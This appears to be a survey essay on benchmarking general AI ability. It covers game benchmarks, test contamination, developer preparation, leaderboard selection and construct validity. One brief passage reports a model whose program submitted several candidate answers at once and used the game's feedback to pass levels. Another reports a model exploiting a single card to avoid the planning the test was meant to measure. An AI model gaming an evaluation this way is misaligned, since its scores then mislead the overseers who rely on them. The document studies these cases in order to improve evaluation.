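Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GameStore*, propose testing machines on all the games that people could invent and enjoy. They give more weight to games that people are more likely to create and pass on, whereas Legg and Hutter gave more weight to environments with short programs. They argue that games sample human abilities well because people designed them as miniature versions of real activities, such as planning, exploring and dealing with others.

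For a first version, the researchers collected popular games from Apple's App Store and the gaming platform Steam and chose 100 that a player could make progress in within a few minutes. A language model wrote a simplified copy of each game, and people played the copies and asked for corrections. The researchers keep 90% of the games private. They compared seven AI models with 106 people, each of whom played ten of the games for two minutes.

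The best model reached 8.5% of the human median. This figure is a geometric mean with a floor of 1%, so it gives great weight to total failures. A model that scored 1% on 35 games and 27% on the other 65 would get 8.5%, although its ordinary average would be 18%. The real results were similar, with models making almost no progress on 30 to 40% of the games and usually scoring between 10% and 30% of the human level on the rest. They did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out how the game world behaved.

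The models could not play in real time, so the harness paused the game every second while they chose their moves. They did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games, so slow reactions do not seem to explain the gap. But the seven models date from 2025 and include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have since risen from almost nothing to nearly the maximum, so the 8.5% is poor evidence about current systems. The collection is also mostly casual games, so it lacks most of the variety that makes the proposal attractive.

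### One game, played many times

Two minutes with a game leaves little time to learn. Epoch AI's EBR-bench instead has models play the introductory part of an obscure board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, ten times. Players explore a wilderness and can achieve up to 21 objectives. Each model takes notes as it goes, and its score is the better of its last two attempts.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) initially reported in July that leading models did not improve over 30 attempts and stayed far below an experienced player, who achieved 20 objectives. The models tried few different decks of cards and repeated the same tactical mistakes.

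That finding did not last long. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that since GPT-6 Astra's release, frontier models have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally equalled the best human. Thirteen people completed the human trial, using a text interface much like the models' own. To measure learning, Epoch AI compares a model's result after eight practice attempts with its result without practice. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice, and other leading models gained two or three. An outside audit had suggested that the set-up may hold models back, so they could be better learners than these gains imply.

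According to Epoch AI, Astra achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card. The best human player had used the same card, so this was not cheating, and finding its potential may have taken insight. But the card let players avoid most of the planning that the test was supposed to measure, so Epoch AI banned it.

EBR-bench is a better test of learning than *AI GameStore* but a much worse test of breadth, because it uses only one game. Results on a single game can also vary greatly with the difficulty setting. On SpireClimb, another benchmark from Epoch AI, models win more than 90% of games of *Slay the Spire* and its sequel at the easiest setting but at most 20% at the hardest.

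### Which humans?

A claim that a machine is "better than the average human" leaves open which humans, which tasks and what conditions, as Aguilera Briones observes. The tests make very different choices:

| Test | People who set the standard |
|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult |
| DeepMind's levels | Skilled adults |
| Burnell and colleagues | A representative sample of adults who finished secondary school |
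| Employment test | People qualified for each job |
| Coffee test | Almost any adult |
| Jones and Bergen | Undergraduates and online volunteers |
| Ying and colleagues | Newcomers with two minutes for each game |
| EBR-bench | Thirteen people with varying experience of games |

*Earthborne Rangers* shows how much the choice between beginners and experts as the standard matters. Before its human trial, Epoch AI guessed that beginners would achieve zero to eight of the game's 21 objectives on their first attempt. Its experienced player achieved 20. A model that achieved ten would exceed the guessed range for beginners but achieve only half as many objectives as the experienced player.

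An expert standard suits an employer, who wants the work done well and doesn't mind how the system learned to do it. For general intelligence, the standard is too strict because no person is an expert at every job, but it is also too lenient because a collection of specialised programs could meet it. The average adult is a better standard for breadth, but most adults owe much of their performance to schooling and practice, so this standard still doesn't separate what people know from how well they can learn.

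Comparing a system with newcomers comes closest to measuring learning ability, which is why ARC Prize also used people who had never seen its games. But a person and a trained language model bring different experience to a new game. The person may have played hundreds of other games, while the model may have been trained on thousands of game guides and on many more games than the person has played. To compare them fairly, a tester would need to know what preparation each had.

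## How can a system pass a general test by preparing for it?

A developer can prepare a system for a test in many ways, and testers seldom know exactly which ones the developer used. Narrow optimisation means preparing a system for one test so that its score rises more than its ability elsewhere. It can also happen by accident, through contamination.

### Memorised test items

The simplest way to pass a test is to know the answers. ARC Prize demonstrated this by publishing a "harness" that replays people's moves and scores 100% on all 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. Partly for this reason, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation never puts scores from the public games on its official leaderboard.

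Memorised answers are harder to spot in a language model. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, was for a while a standard test of programming ability. A model must change the code so that hidden tests pass. But the problems and the human programmers' solutions are public online, and in February 2026 OpenAI reported that leading models could recall details of some of them. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

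The two faults make each other worse, because a model that remembers the original solution will pass the faulty tests, while a capable model that finds a different correct solution may fail them. At least 82 of the 500 problems (16%) have faulty tests, so a model that scored well above 84% would have to pass some of them, which is a reason to suspect that it remembered the solutions. The audit does not show how many points any model gained in this way. The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that OpenAI picked because models struggled with them.

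To measure how much memory raises a model's score, researchers need new questions that are as hard as the old ones. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote about 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. The new problems, called GSM1k, took a similar number of steps to solve, and people did about as well on them. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new set. The drop tended to be larger for models that were better at predicting the wording of the old problems, which suggests that they had been trained on them. The best models of the time showed almost no drop.

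If the new problems were not matched to the old ones in difficulty, a lower score could mean only that they were harder. Even with matching, GSM1k detects only memory of particular problems. A model trained on a million imitations of school arithmetic problems would do equally well on both sets.

Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) developed the idea further in *MathArena*, which tests models on mathematics competitions soon after the organisers publish the problems. They compared results on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American school competition, and found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 results. But several of the 2025 problems closely resembled problems already online, so even a recent problem may not be new.

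### Lookalike tasks

A system cannot memorise tasks that the organisers keep secret, but it can practise on imitations. Suppose each task in a test combines three rules from a pool of 50, such as "objects fall" or "copy the largest shape". There are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 combinations. A developer who has worked out the pool from the public tasks can generate a million tasks by computer, about 51 for each combination. A private task from the same pool may use a grid that has never existed before, but the system has practised that combination of rules dozens of times and only has to recognise it.

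Combining more rules in each task gives limited protection. Five rules per task allow about 2.1 million combinations. A developer who generates a million random tasks would miss 62% of them, but one who generates ten million would miss less than 1%. Adding new rules protects better. If the designers secretly add ten rules to the pool of 50, 43% of all three-rule combinations include at least one rule the developer never practised, no matter how many tasks the developer generated from the original pool.

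*ARC-AGI-3* describes an easy way to train a model on many puzzles like the older ARC ones. A developer asks the model to invent and solve such puzzles, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that produced correct solutions, and repeats the process. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this has happened with frontier models, intentionally or not.

ARC Prize's published evidence that models have trained on ARC data comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gave the model grids of numbers, with a prompt that did not mention ARC or its colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. A model picking two different colours at random from ARC's ten would get both right about once in 90 tries.

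This is strong evidence that Gemini's training included a lot of ARC material. It is not evidence that Google generated lookalikes, because the public puzzles have been online since 2019 and people usually display them in these colours. It does not show that the model had seen any private puzzles. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge they cannot tell whether the exposure was deliberate or how much it raised the score.

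The winners of the 2025 ARC competition trained on lookalike tasks, which the rules allowed, and published their methods. Vahdati and colleagues report that the winners needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2. The lookalikes helped, but they were not enough for a small model with limited computing power to solve the test.

In *Witness*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how far such practice carries over. Players of their puzzles draw a path across a grid and must discover the hidden rules that make a path acceptable. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 22 games. On four of these, its average score rose from 2.9 to 14.7 out of 100. On alternative sets of boards with the same rules, it rose from 2.6 to 11.9. On 17 private games whose rules were not in the training games, it rose only from 2.1 to 5.4. One game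 accounts for most of the first two gains, so their exact sizes mean little, but practice appears to have helped most where the rules were familiar.

Outside such experiments, people usually infer preparation from a gap between scores on two tests, but a difference in difficulty can produce the same gap. Vahdati and colleagues found that scores fell by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, whatever method a system used. But *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first test and 300 seconds to solve one from the second, so we would expect a large drop even without preparation. Similarly, models did much worse on HardcoreLogic, a 2026 benchmark cited by Ning and colleagues, when familiar types of puzzle appeared in unusual variants, but those variants may also be harder.

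### Strategies written into the harness

Developers can also put the preparation in the harness and leave the model unchanged. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two ways of doing this. In task-specific overfitting, someone builds a harness for particular games they already know. In domain-specific overfitting, the harness contains strategies for ARC-like games in general. In both cases, the score partly measures the intelligence of the person who wrote the harness. General-purpose settings, such as those in the dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol, contain no strategy for the games.

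ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of the game TR87 without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

The first result shows that Opus 4.6 could read the screen and carry out a good strategy, so an inability to read the screen does not explain its score of zero without the harness. ARC Prize also concludes that success with such a harness does not carry over to unseen games. The example is weaker support for that conclusion, because Opus 4.6 may have failed at BP35 only because that game is harder. TR87 is also not one of the three games that the paper names as targets, so if the Duke researchers had not seen it, their harness did carry over to at least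 one new game.

Extra computation can be mistaken for a better strategy. Chollet and colleagues describe a harness by the company Poetiq that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but also raised the cost from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle. To find out how much the harness itself contributed, a tester would have to run Gemini without it at $31 a puzzle.

### The best of many attempts

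A developer can raise a reported score without improving the system by testing many versions and reporting only the best result. Suppose 27 versions of a model each have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, and their successes are independent. On a test of 100 questions, their scores will typically differ from 50% by about five points, and the best of the 27 will score about 60% on average. That version's expected score on a new test is still 50%.

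*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is a study of Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It reports that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the results they liked, and that Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The version Meta promoted, which it had tuned for conversation, ranked second. The publicly downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

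The organisers of Chatbot Arena disputed parts of the study and replied that they continue to collect votes after a release, which should correct a lucky early score. This is a good answer to the problem of luck, but it does not help if the versions really differ and the company picks the one that visitors like best. That version's high score would accurately reflect visitors' preferences, but pleasing visitors in a short chat may have little to do with ability elsewhere.

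ARC Prize uses two sets of hidden puzzles to avoid picking a winner that was merely lucky. In 2025, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries. Teams could track their progress on one set of 120 puzzles during the competition, but the final ranking used a different 120, so a lucky score on the first set gave no advantage.

A system can also make many attempts within a single test. When Ning and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 a harness called Prime-Agent, which lets a model write and run programs, the model's score on the private games rose from 30.6 to 68.1. On some levels, a program submitted three or more possible paths at once and used the game to find the right one. Without credit for those levels, the score falls to 55.3.

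### Did Anthropic prepare Claude Opus 5 for ARC-AGI-3?

In July 2026, Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, about twenty times the score of its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not explain the gain. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the test's format became public, and so could have trained it on similar puzzles. The article calls this plausible but offers no direct evidence.

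Guanghan Ning had already tested Opus 5 on Witness, then his private benchmark. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on puzzles of the same genre, though the Witness results could not show what data Anthropic had used.

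Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results did not rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. A puzzle with common mechanics may not test novelty, and one bad result on an unusual puzzle could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite being far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

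In September, Ning and colleagues published results that allow a closer comparison. Their scores are lower than in July, so the test or its set-up must have changed.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 divided by Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 1.5 | 30.2 | 20 |
| Witness, minimal harness similar to ARC's | 3.3 | 11.3 | 3.4 |
| Witness, usual harness but with a raw grid | 11.0 | 30.3 | 2.8 |
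| Witness, usual harness | 22.8 | 30.6 | 1.3 |

The usual Witness harness describes the board in text, lists recent attempts and stores the model's guesses about the rules. When the researchers replaced the text with a raw grid, Opus 4.8's score fell by half and Opus 5's barely fell. So part of the contrast between the two benchmarks comes from how they present the games, because ARC-AGI-3 gives a large advantage to a model that can read raw grids and Witness normally does not.

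This does not settle the dispute, because reading raw grids is a useful general skill that a model would also learn by practising ARC-like games. The remaining difference, between factors of 3.4 and 20, is hard to interpret because Opus 4.8's starting score was so low. Completing one more game efficiently would have raised its ARC-AGI-3 score to about 3.3% and reduced the factor from 20 to 9.

On a separate set of eight games, Opus 5 scored 59.9 without being told the rules and 97.8 when it was told them. Its main difficulty was therefore discovering the rules, so trouble following them does not explain the smaller gain on Witness. ARC-AGI-3 is also meant to test rule discovery, and a large general improvement in that ability should have appeared on both benchmarks.

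GPT-6 Astra shows a similar mismatch. It scored twice as high as Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, but slightly lower on Witness (27.6 against 30.6). However, the main Witness score covers only the first five levels of each game. Over all twenty levels, Astra did better than Opus 5 and finished 10 of its 85 runs, while Opus 5 finished 2.

Together, the results make it fairly likely that the model had some preparation for ARC-like games, but they cannot show how much of the gain came from it. Anthropic could clear up much of the uncertainty by saying what it trained the model on. Otherwise, the best evidence would come from testing the model on several new kinds of game that people find about as hard as those in ARC-AGI-3.

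### Defences and their costs

The most common defence is to keep the test tasks private. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks models on a combined index of many tests, moved 60% of that index to tests with private questions or answers. It had already given such tests more weight in September "to prevent gaming". After the October change, the best model's lead over the best open-weights model (one anyone can download and run) grew from 3 points to 12, possibly because the makers of open-weights models had prepared more for the public tests. But Artificial Analysis introduced, upgraded and dropped several tests at the same time, so the new ones may measure different things.

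Privacy can also fail. To test a commercial model, the organisers normally have to send the questions to the developer's computers, which is why ARC Prize calls one of its sets "semi-private". Lukas Donkers told Push to Talk, for *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, that developers could train directly on ARC Prize's private games if they ever leaked. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes, so faults in a private test may go unnoticed for years. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because its problems were public.

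Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* goes further and conceals even the type of task. It contains 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game that Epoch AI does not name, so developers can't easily prepare for it. But readers can't judge what a high score means without knowing the game, and a well-known game may be in the training data anyway.

ARC-AGI-3 makes its private games unlike its public ones, which in practice adds unseen rules to the pool and is the best protection against lookalikes. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one. A developer can still prepare for the general format, such as the grids, the controls and the kinds of physics the designers allow.

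New kinds of game are also expensive to invent. ARC Prize set up a game studio to make them and found that thinking of a game was often harder than programming it. Testing people is relatively cheap. At ARC Prize's figure of $12.78 per attempt, testing ten people on each of the 135 games comes to about $17,000 before bonuses, roughly the price of one of Astra's cheaper runs.

Organisers could use each test only once, as mathematics competitions do. This prevents developers from learning from earlier rounds, but scores are hard to compare because editions differ in difficulty. One-off tests also tend to be short. The AIME's two papers have 30 problems in total, so a model that solves half of them on average will often score nine percentage points too high or too low by chance.

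Computers can generate new tasks much more cheaply than people can. For Witness, Ning and colleagues give their program an idea for a rule, and it produces a game. The program writes two independent versions of the rule and compares them, checks that the rule excludes some paths that would otherwise work, and looks for overlap with earlier rules. It then discards levels that are too easy to solve by chance. Only 3% of candidate levels survived. The researchers acknowledge that these checks cannot guarantee that a rule is new to a language model. Anyone with a copy of the program can also generate similar games, so it protects a test only if developers cannot generate the private rules.

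The last defence is to ask developers what they trained on. We know that OpenAI trained o3 on public ARC puzzles because the company said so, though it did not say how much difference this made. Full disclosure would reveal companies' trade secrets, and outsiders could not easily check it. Developers may not know everything in their own data. ARC Prize can require its competition winners to publish their methods, but it cannot require this of the companies whose models get the highest scores.

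### Can preparation produce general ability?

Preparing a system for enough kinds of task might produce general ability, although these defences assume that preparation spoils a test. Ning suggests that this happened in programming. Developers first aimed at simple benchmarks such as HumanEval, then at harder contests with new problems, and ended up with systems that do real software work. He expects ARC-AGI-3 to attract the most training effort at first, and models to handle a wider range of abstract problems as researchers add unusual cases.

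His own experiment gives this some support. After training on the 22 Witness games, Qwen3.8-27B also improved by an average of 4.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 6.2) on four outside tests of finding rules and testing hypotheses. The clearest gains were in breaking invented ciphers and choosing informative experiments, neither of which involves drawing paths on a grid. The same training did not help a smaller model. The researchers also compared the trained model only with its untrained version, so the gain could have come from extra training in general rather than practice with hidden rules.

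People prepare for tests too, and sometimes become more capable as a result. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) estimates that each additional year of schooling raises intelligence test scores by one to five points, yet schooling does not disqualify anyone from taking the tests. Human reasoning can also depend on knowledge of the subject, so *ARC-AGI-3* overstates the difference when it claims that only language models' reasoning does. In a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, only about one person in ten chooses the right cards to check an abstract rule about letters and numbers, but most people succeed when the same logic applies to a rule about under-age drinking.

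It is therefore wrong to dismiss a score just because the system prepared. If the system also improved on tasks that the preparation did not cover, it has become more general, and the preparation was not cheating.

Preparation counts as experience, and machines can get far more of it than people. At five minutes each, a million ARC-AGI-2 puzzles would take a person more than 28 years of eight-hour days. A system with that much practice may be very capable, but its success on the next such puzzle is poor evidence that it learns as efficiently as someone seeing one for the first time.

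## How can one tell what such a test measures?

Practice may raise the ability behind a test score, or only the score. To tell which, a tester has to know what the score measures. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. The term comes from a committee of American psychologists who worked on testing standards in the early 1950s. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), by two of the committee's members, explained how to defend the claim that a test measures something nobody can observe directly.

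### Checking a test without a yardstick

An employer who gives applicants a block puzzle doesn't need to care what the puzzle measures, as long as high scorers turn out to be good workers. A test of general intelligence can't be justified this way, because any outcome used to check its scores would be open to the same doubts as the test itself.

Cronbach and Meehl propose treating the quality being tested as part of a theory. The theory predicts what should and should not be related to that quality, and the tester checks these predictions. A successful prediction supports both the theory and the test, while a failed one counts against the theory or the test without showing which is wrong.

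A test can end up more trustworthy than the judgements that first supported it. People first trusted thermometers because they roughly agreed with the sense of touch, and now trust them more than touch. Similarly, Alfred Binet's early intelligence test won acceptance because its results tended to match teachers' opinions. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 but three teachers called the child stupid, psychologists would look for an explanation of the teachers' opinions.

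Four checks matter most for a test of general intelligence:

- Scores should agree with scores on other tests of the same quality.
- Scores should not depend on irrelevant skills, such as coping with an awkward question format.
- Scores should help to predict performance elsewhere.
- The same score should mean the same thing in every group that takes the test. Psychologists call this measurement invariance.

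Cronbach and Meehl also pass on the point that a test is still a good measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the score, but a poor one if coaching improves only the score.

None of these checks can settle whether a test is valid if people mean different things by the quality it is supposed to measure. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open attacks on others and a second includes hidden hostility, so evidence that convinces the second that a test is valid may convince the first that it is not. Aguilera Briones argues that the leading definitions of AGI differ in this way, so that they measure separate quantities instead of giving rival estimates of one. A test could therefore be valid for Chollet, who is interested in efficient learning, and invalid for someone who takes intelligence to mean the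 range of things a system can already do.

### Agreement and independence

Correlations can set rough limits on how much of a score reflects the intended quality. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, a test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, which they define as irrelevant to creativity. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, so at least 16% of what the test reliably measures is not creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with performance on a problem that requires creativity, a tentative lower limit for the creative share is 36%. The true share would then lie between 36% and 84%.

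ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-3 are both meant to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems, but they can give opposite results for the same model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, did very well on ARC-AGI-1 and very badly on ARC-AGI-3. At least one of these scores must be a poor guide to that ability, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

Testers can also compare groups that ought to score differently. Vahdati and colleagues report that the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, while GPT-4o, which could converse, translate and write programs, scored 5%. The two may not have been given the same puzzles, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Chollet could accept this ranking because he defines intelligence by learning, not breadth. The ranking is a problem for anyone who treats an ARC-AGI-1 score as a measure of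 generality, because a specialist in grid puzzles beat a far more versatile system.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied the first two checks on a large scale. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and tested whether benchmarks with the same stated subject ranked the models similarly. The rankings from reasoning benchmarks were similar to one another, but they were about as similar to the rankings from knowledge benchmarks.

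The researchers then tried to predict which questions each model would answer correctly, first assuming that a model has one ability across a pair of benchmarks, then that it has a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Assuming separate abilities improved the score by only 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark. On this evidence, "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks rank models in much the same order.

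These correlations may reflect differences among the models more than anything about the benchmarks. The models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and differences in size and release date can produce such correlations, just as they can produce the general factor. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the general dimension from their data.

The check for independence is also harder to apply to a test of general intelligence, because general ability should help with almost every mental task. High correlations with tests of mathematics or reading therefore don't count against such a test. The tester has to find out whether scores depend on skills that clearly should not matter, and the format of the questions is a good place to start. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests). They found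 that two benchmarks ranked models similarly if both used a language model to grade free answers. Once they accounted for this, benchmarks on the same subject ranked models no more similarly than benchmarks on different subjects.

One benchmark of social bias shows how an irrelevant skill can dominate a test's scores. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or merely because it reasons badly. Accuracy on this benchmark correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with other measures of bias.

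### What benchmark designers do in practice

Raji and colleagues made an influential early criticism in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title refers to a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. Raji and colleagues thought that researchers made a similar claim for benchmarks such as ImageNet (recognising pictures) and GLUE (understanding language). Designers had assembled these benchmarks from whatever tasks were available, yet other researchers treated progress on them as progress towards general ability.

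An opinion poll of 1,000 people can represent a country because pollsters have a defined population and some way of drawing from it at random. Defenders of a test could compare its tasks to such a sample, but nobody has a list of all the tasks that require intelligence. The nearest thing to one is Legg and Hutter's set of all computable environments, and the results depend on how the tester weights those environments.

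Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well designers support their claims. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then answered the same set of questions about each paper. Their main counts were:

| What the designers did | Share of benchmarks |
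|---|---|
| Defined the quality they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams | 38.2% |
| Compared results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Estimated uncertainty or used statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) concerned a quality whose meaning researchers dispute. Reusing exams creates other problems. For example, the AIME forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it may not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

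These counts are approximate, because two reviewers who read the same paper often disagreed (their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also stops at 2024, and practice may have improved since. But even a large error in the counts would not change the finding that most designers never compared their benchmark with another meant to measure something similar, the first check Cronbach and Meehl would have asked for.

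### Right answers from unintended rules

Cronbach and Meehl recommend watching how people arrive at their answers. If students fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, their low scores are not evidence that they are bad at mathematics. Testers should also check how people reach correct answers, since they may not have used the ability the test is meant to measure.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* compared the rules that models and people gave for their answers to ConceptARC, a set of simple ARC-style puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". Three models from 2025 attempted 480 puzzles and stated the rule behind each answer. They received the grids as numbers in one run and as images in another, and could write programs in both. The researchers judged whether each rule was the intended one,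 an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong, and did the same for people's rules from an earlier study.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the values that appeared least often, sorted them and returned the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and happened to give the right answer.

| Solver and format | Correct answers | Of these: intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclassified |
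|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, numbers | 76% | 73% | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, numbers | 60% | 72% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, numbers | 55% | 80% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| o3, images | 29% | 70% | 19% | 11% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 7% | 58% | 6% | 33% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 6% | 79% | 4% | 18% | 0% |
| People, images | 73% | 74% | 3% | 4% | 19% |

When the tasks were given as numbers, o3 scored slightly higher than people, but about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The size of this gap is uncertain because many people gave a vague rule or none at all. If all of them had used unintended rules, the human figure would rise to 26%, though that is unlikely. The image results for Claude and Gemini are based on only about 30 correct answers each.

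Ranking the models by how often they find the intended rule, rather than by accuracy, can also change the order. Claude and o3 both found the intended rule for about 57% of the puzzles in number form, including those they answered wrongly, but o3's accuracy was 21 points higher. Claude more often found the intended rule and then made a mistake in the grid, while o3 more often got the grid right without finding the intended rule.

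A model could solve a puzzle one way and state a rule that describes another, even though the researchers found that the rule and the answer matched in over 90% of the cases they examined. The stated rules also varied between attempts. When the models did 48 of the puzzles three times, their rules fell into the same category every time in only slightly more than half of the cases.

An unintended rule can still be intelligent, and scientists value a program that notices a pattern they missed. Claude's rule about the second smallest value is objectionable because it would fail on a new grid with different numbers, so the best way to expose such rules is to test each one on more grids.

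For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids instead of the usual three. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

If the model had either fully grasped a rule or missed it, both of those last figures would have been 63%. If its successes had been independent of the puzzle, it would have completed all ten grids only 1% of the time. The actual result lies between these two cases, which suggests that the model often had a partial rule or misapplied a correct one. A solver who understood every rule but made a careless error on one grid in twenty would complete all ten 60% of the time, so such errors could explain part of the shortfall. Qwen3.5-27B is a fairly small open-weights model, and stronger ones may be more consistent.

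In a further experiment, Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the three examples that come with each puzzle, and it completed all ten grids for 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples per puzzle, the figure rose to 58%. This suggests that the network learned partial rules when it had only three examples, because many rules fitted those examples but failed later.

### Performance and competence

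Psychologists distinguish performance, what someone does on a particular occasion, from competence, the underlying ability. A person who knows a language well may still stumble over a sentence when tired. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Chaz Firestone (2020) argued that researchers should apply this distinction when comparing people with machines. A machine may fail because of something in the test that has little to do with the ability, or succeed through means that people lack.

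The image results on ConceptARC illustrate the first possibility. o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the image puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%. Gemini stated the rule for about 24% and produced the right grid for 6%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so their scores understated how much they understood. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) had already found that a version of GPT-4 that could process images did substantially worse on ConceptARC than the text-only version.

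Being able to write code to analyse the images raised o3's accuracy from 6% to 29%. People had no such tool, so the comparison was unequal in both directions. o3 had more trouble than people in seeing the grid, but could measure it exactly once it had written a suitable program.

The number format also gives a model shortcuts that people lacked. One puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects, and Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by the number that stood for their colour. People who saw the puzzle as a picture had no numbers to sort by. They might use similar shortcuts if they received the puzzles as rows of digits, but the ConceptARC researchers did not test this.

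Firestone suggests making the conditions more equal by giving machines some human limits or giving people some machine limits. Testers can also give each group a version of the task that suits it, as when an animal psychologist tests a dog with smells and a monkey with pictures. This is fairer to both, but the tester then has to show that the two versions require the same ability.

The distinction can be used to explain away any result, since an enthusiast can blame every failure on the format and a sceptic can put every success down to a trick. Either explanation needs its own evidence. If the format caused a failure, changing the format should remove it, as happened when Claude Opus 4.6 played one ARC-AGI-3 game with a new harness. Someone who suspects a trick should be able to construct a case where it fails.

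### Predicting success elsewhere

A general test should help its users predict how a model will perform on tasks outside the test. A total score is poorly suited to this, because two models that both score 70% may fail on entirely different questions, and users cannot tell from the total which model will cope with a new task.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated the questions as well as the models. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, including logical reasoning, attention and several kinds of knowledge. A language model rated every question in 63 tasks on each scale, from 0 upwards, and the researchers tested 15 language models on those tasks. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

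Suppose a model has an ability of 4 in reasoning and 2 in specialised knowledge. It will probably solve a question that demands 3 in reasoning and 1 in knowledge, but fail one that demands 1 and 4, even though the total demand is only slightly higher. The ratings can also show that a benchmark measures something other than its label suggests. Researchers had used questions from a civil service examination to test logical reasoning, but the ratings showed that these questions also demanded specialised knowledge.

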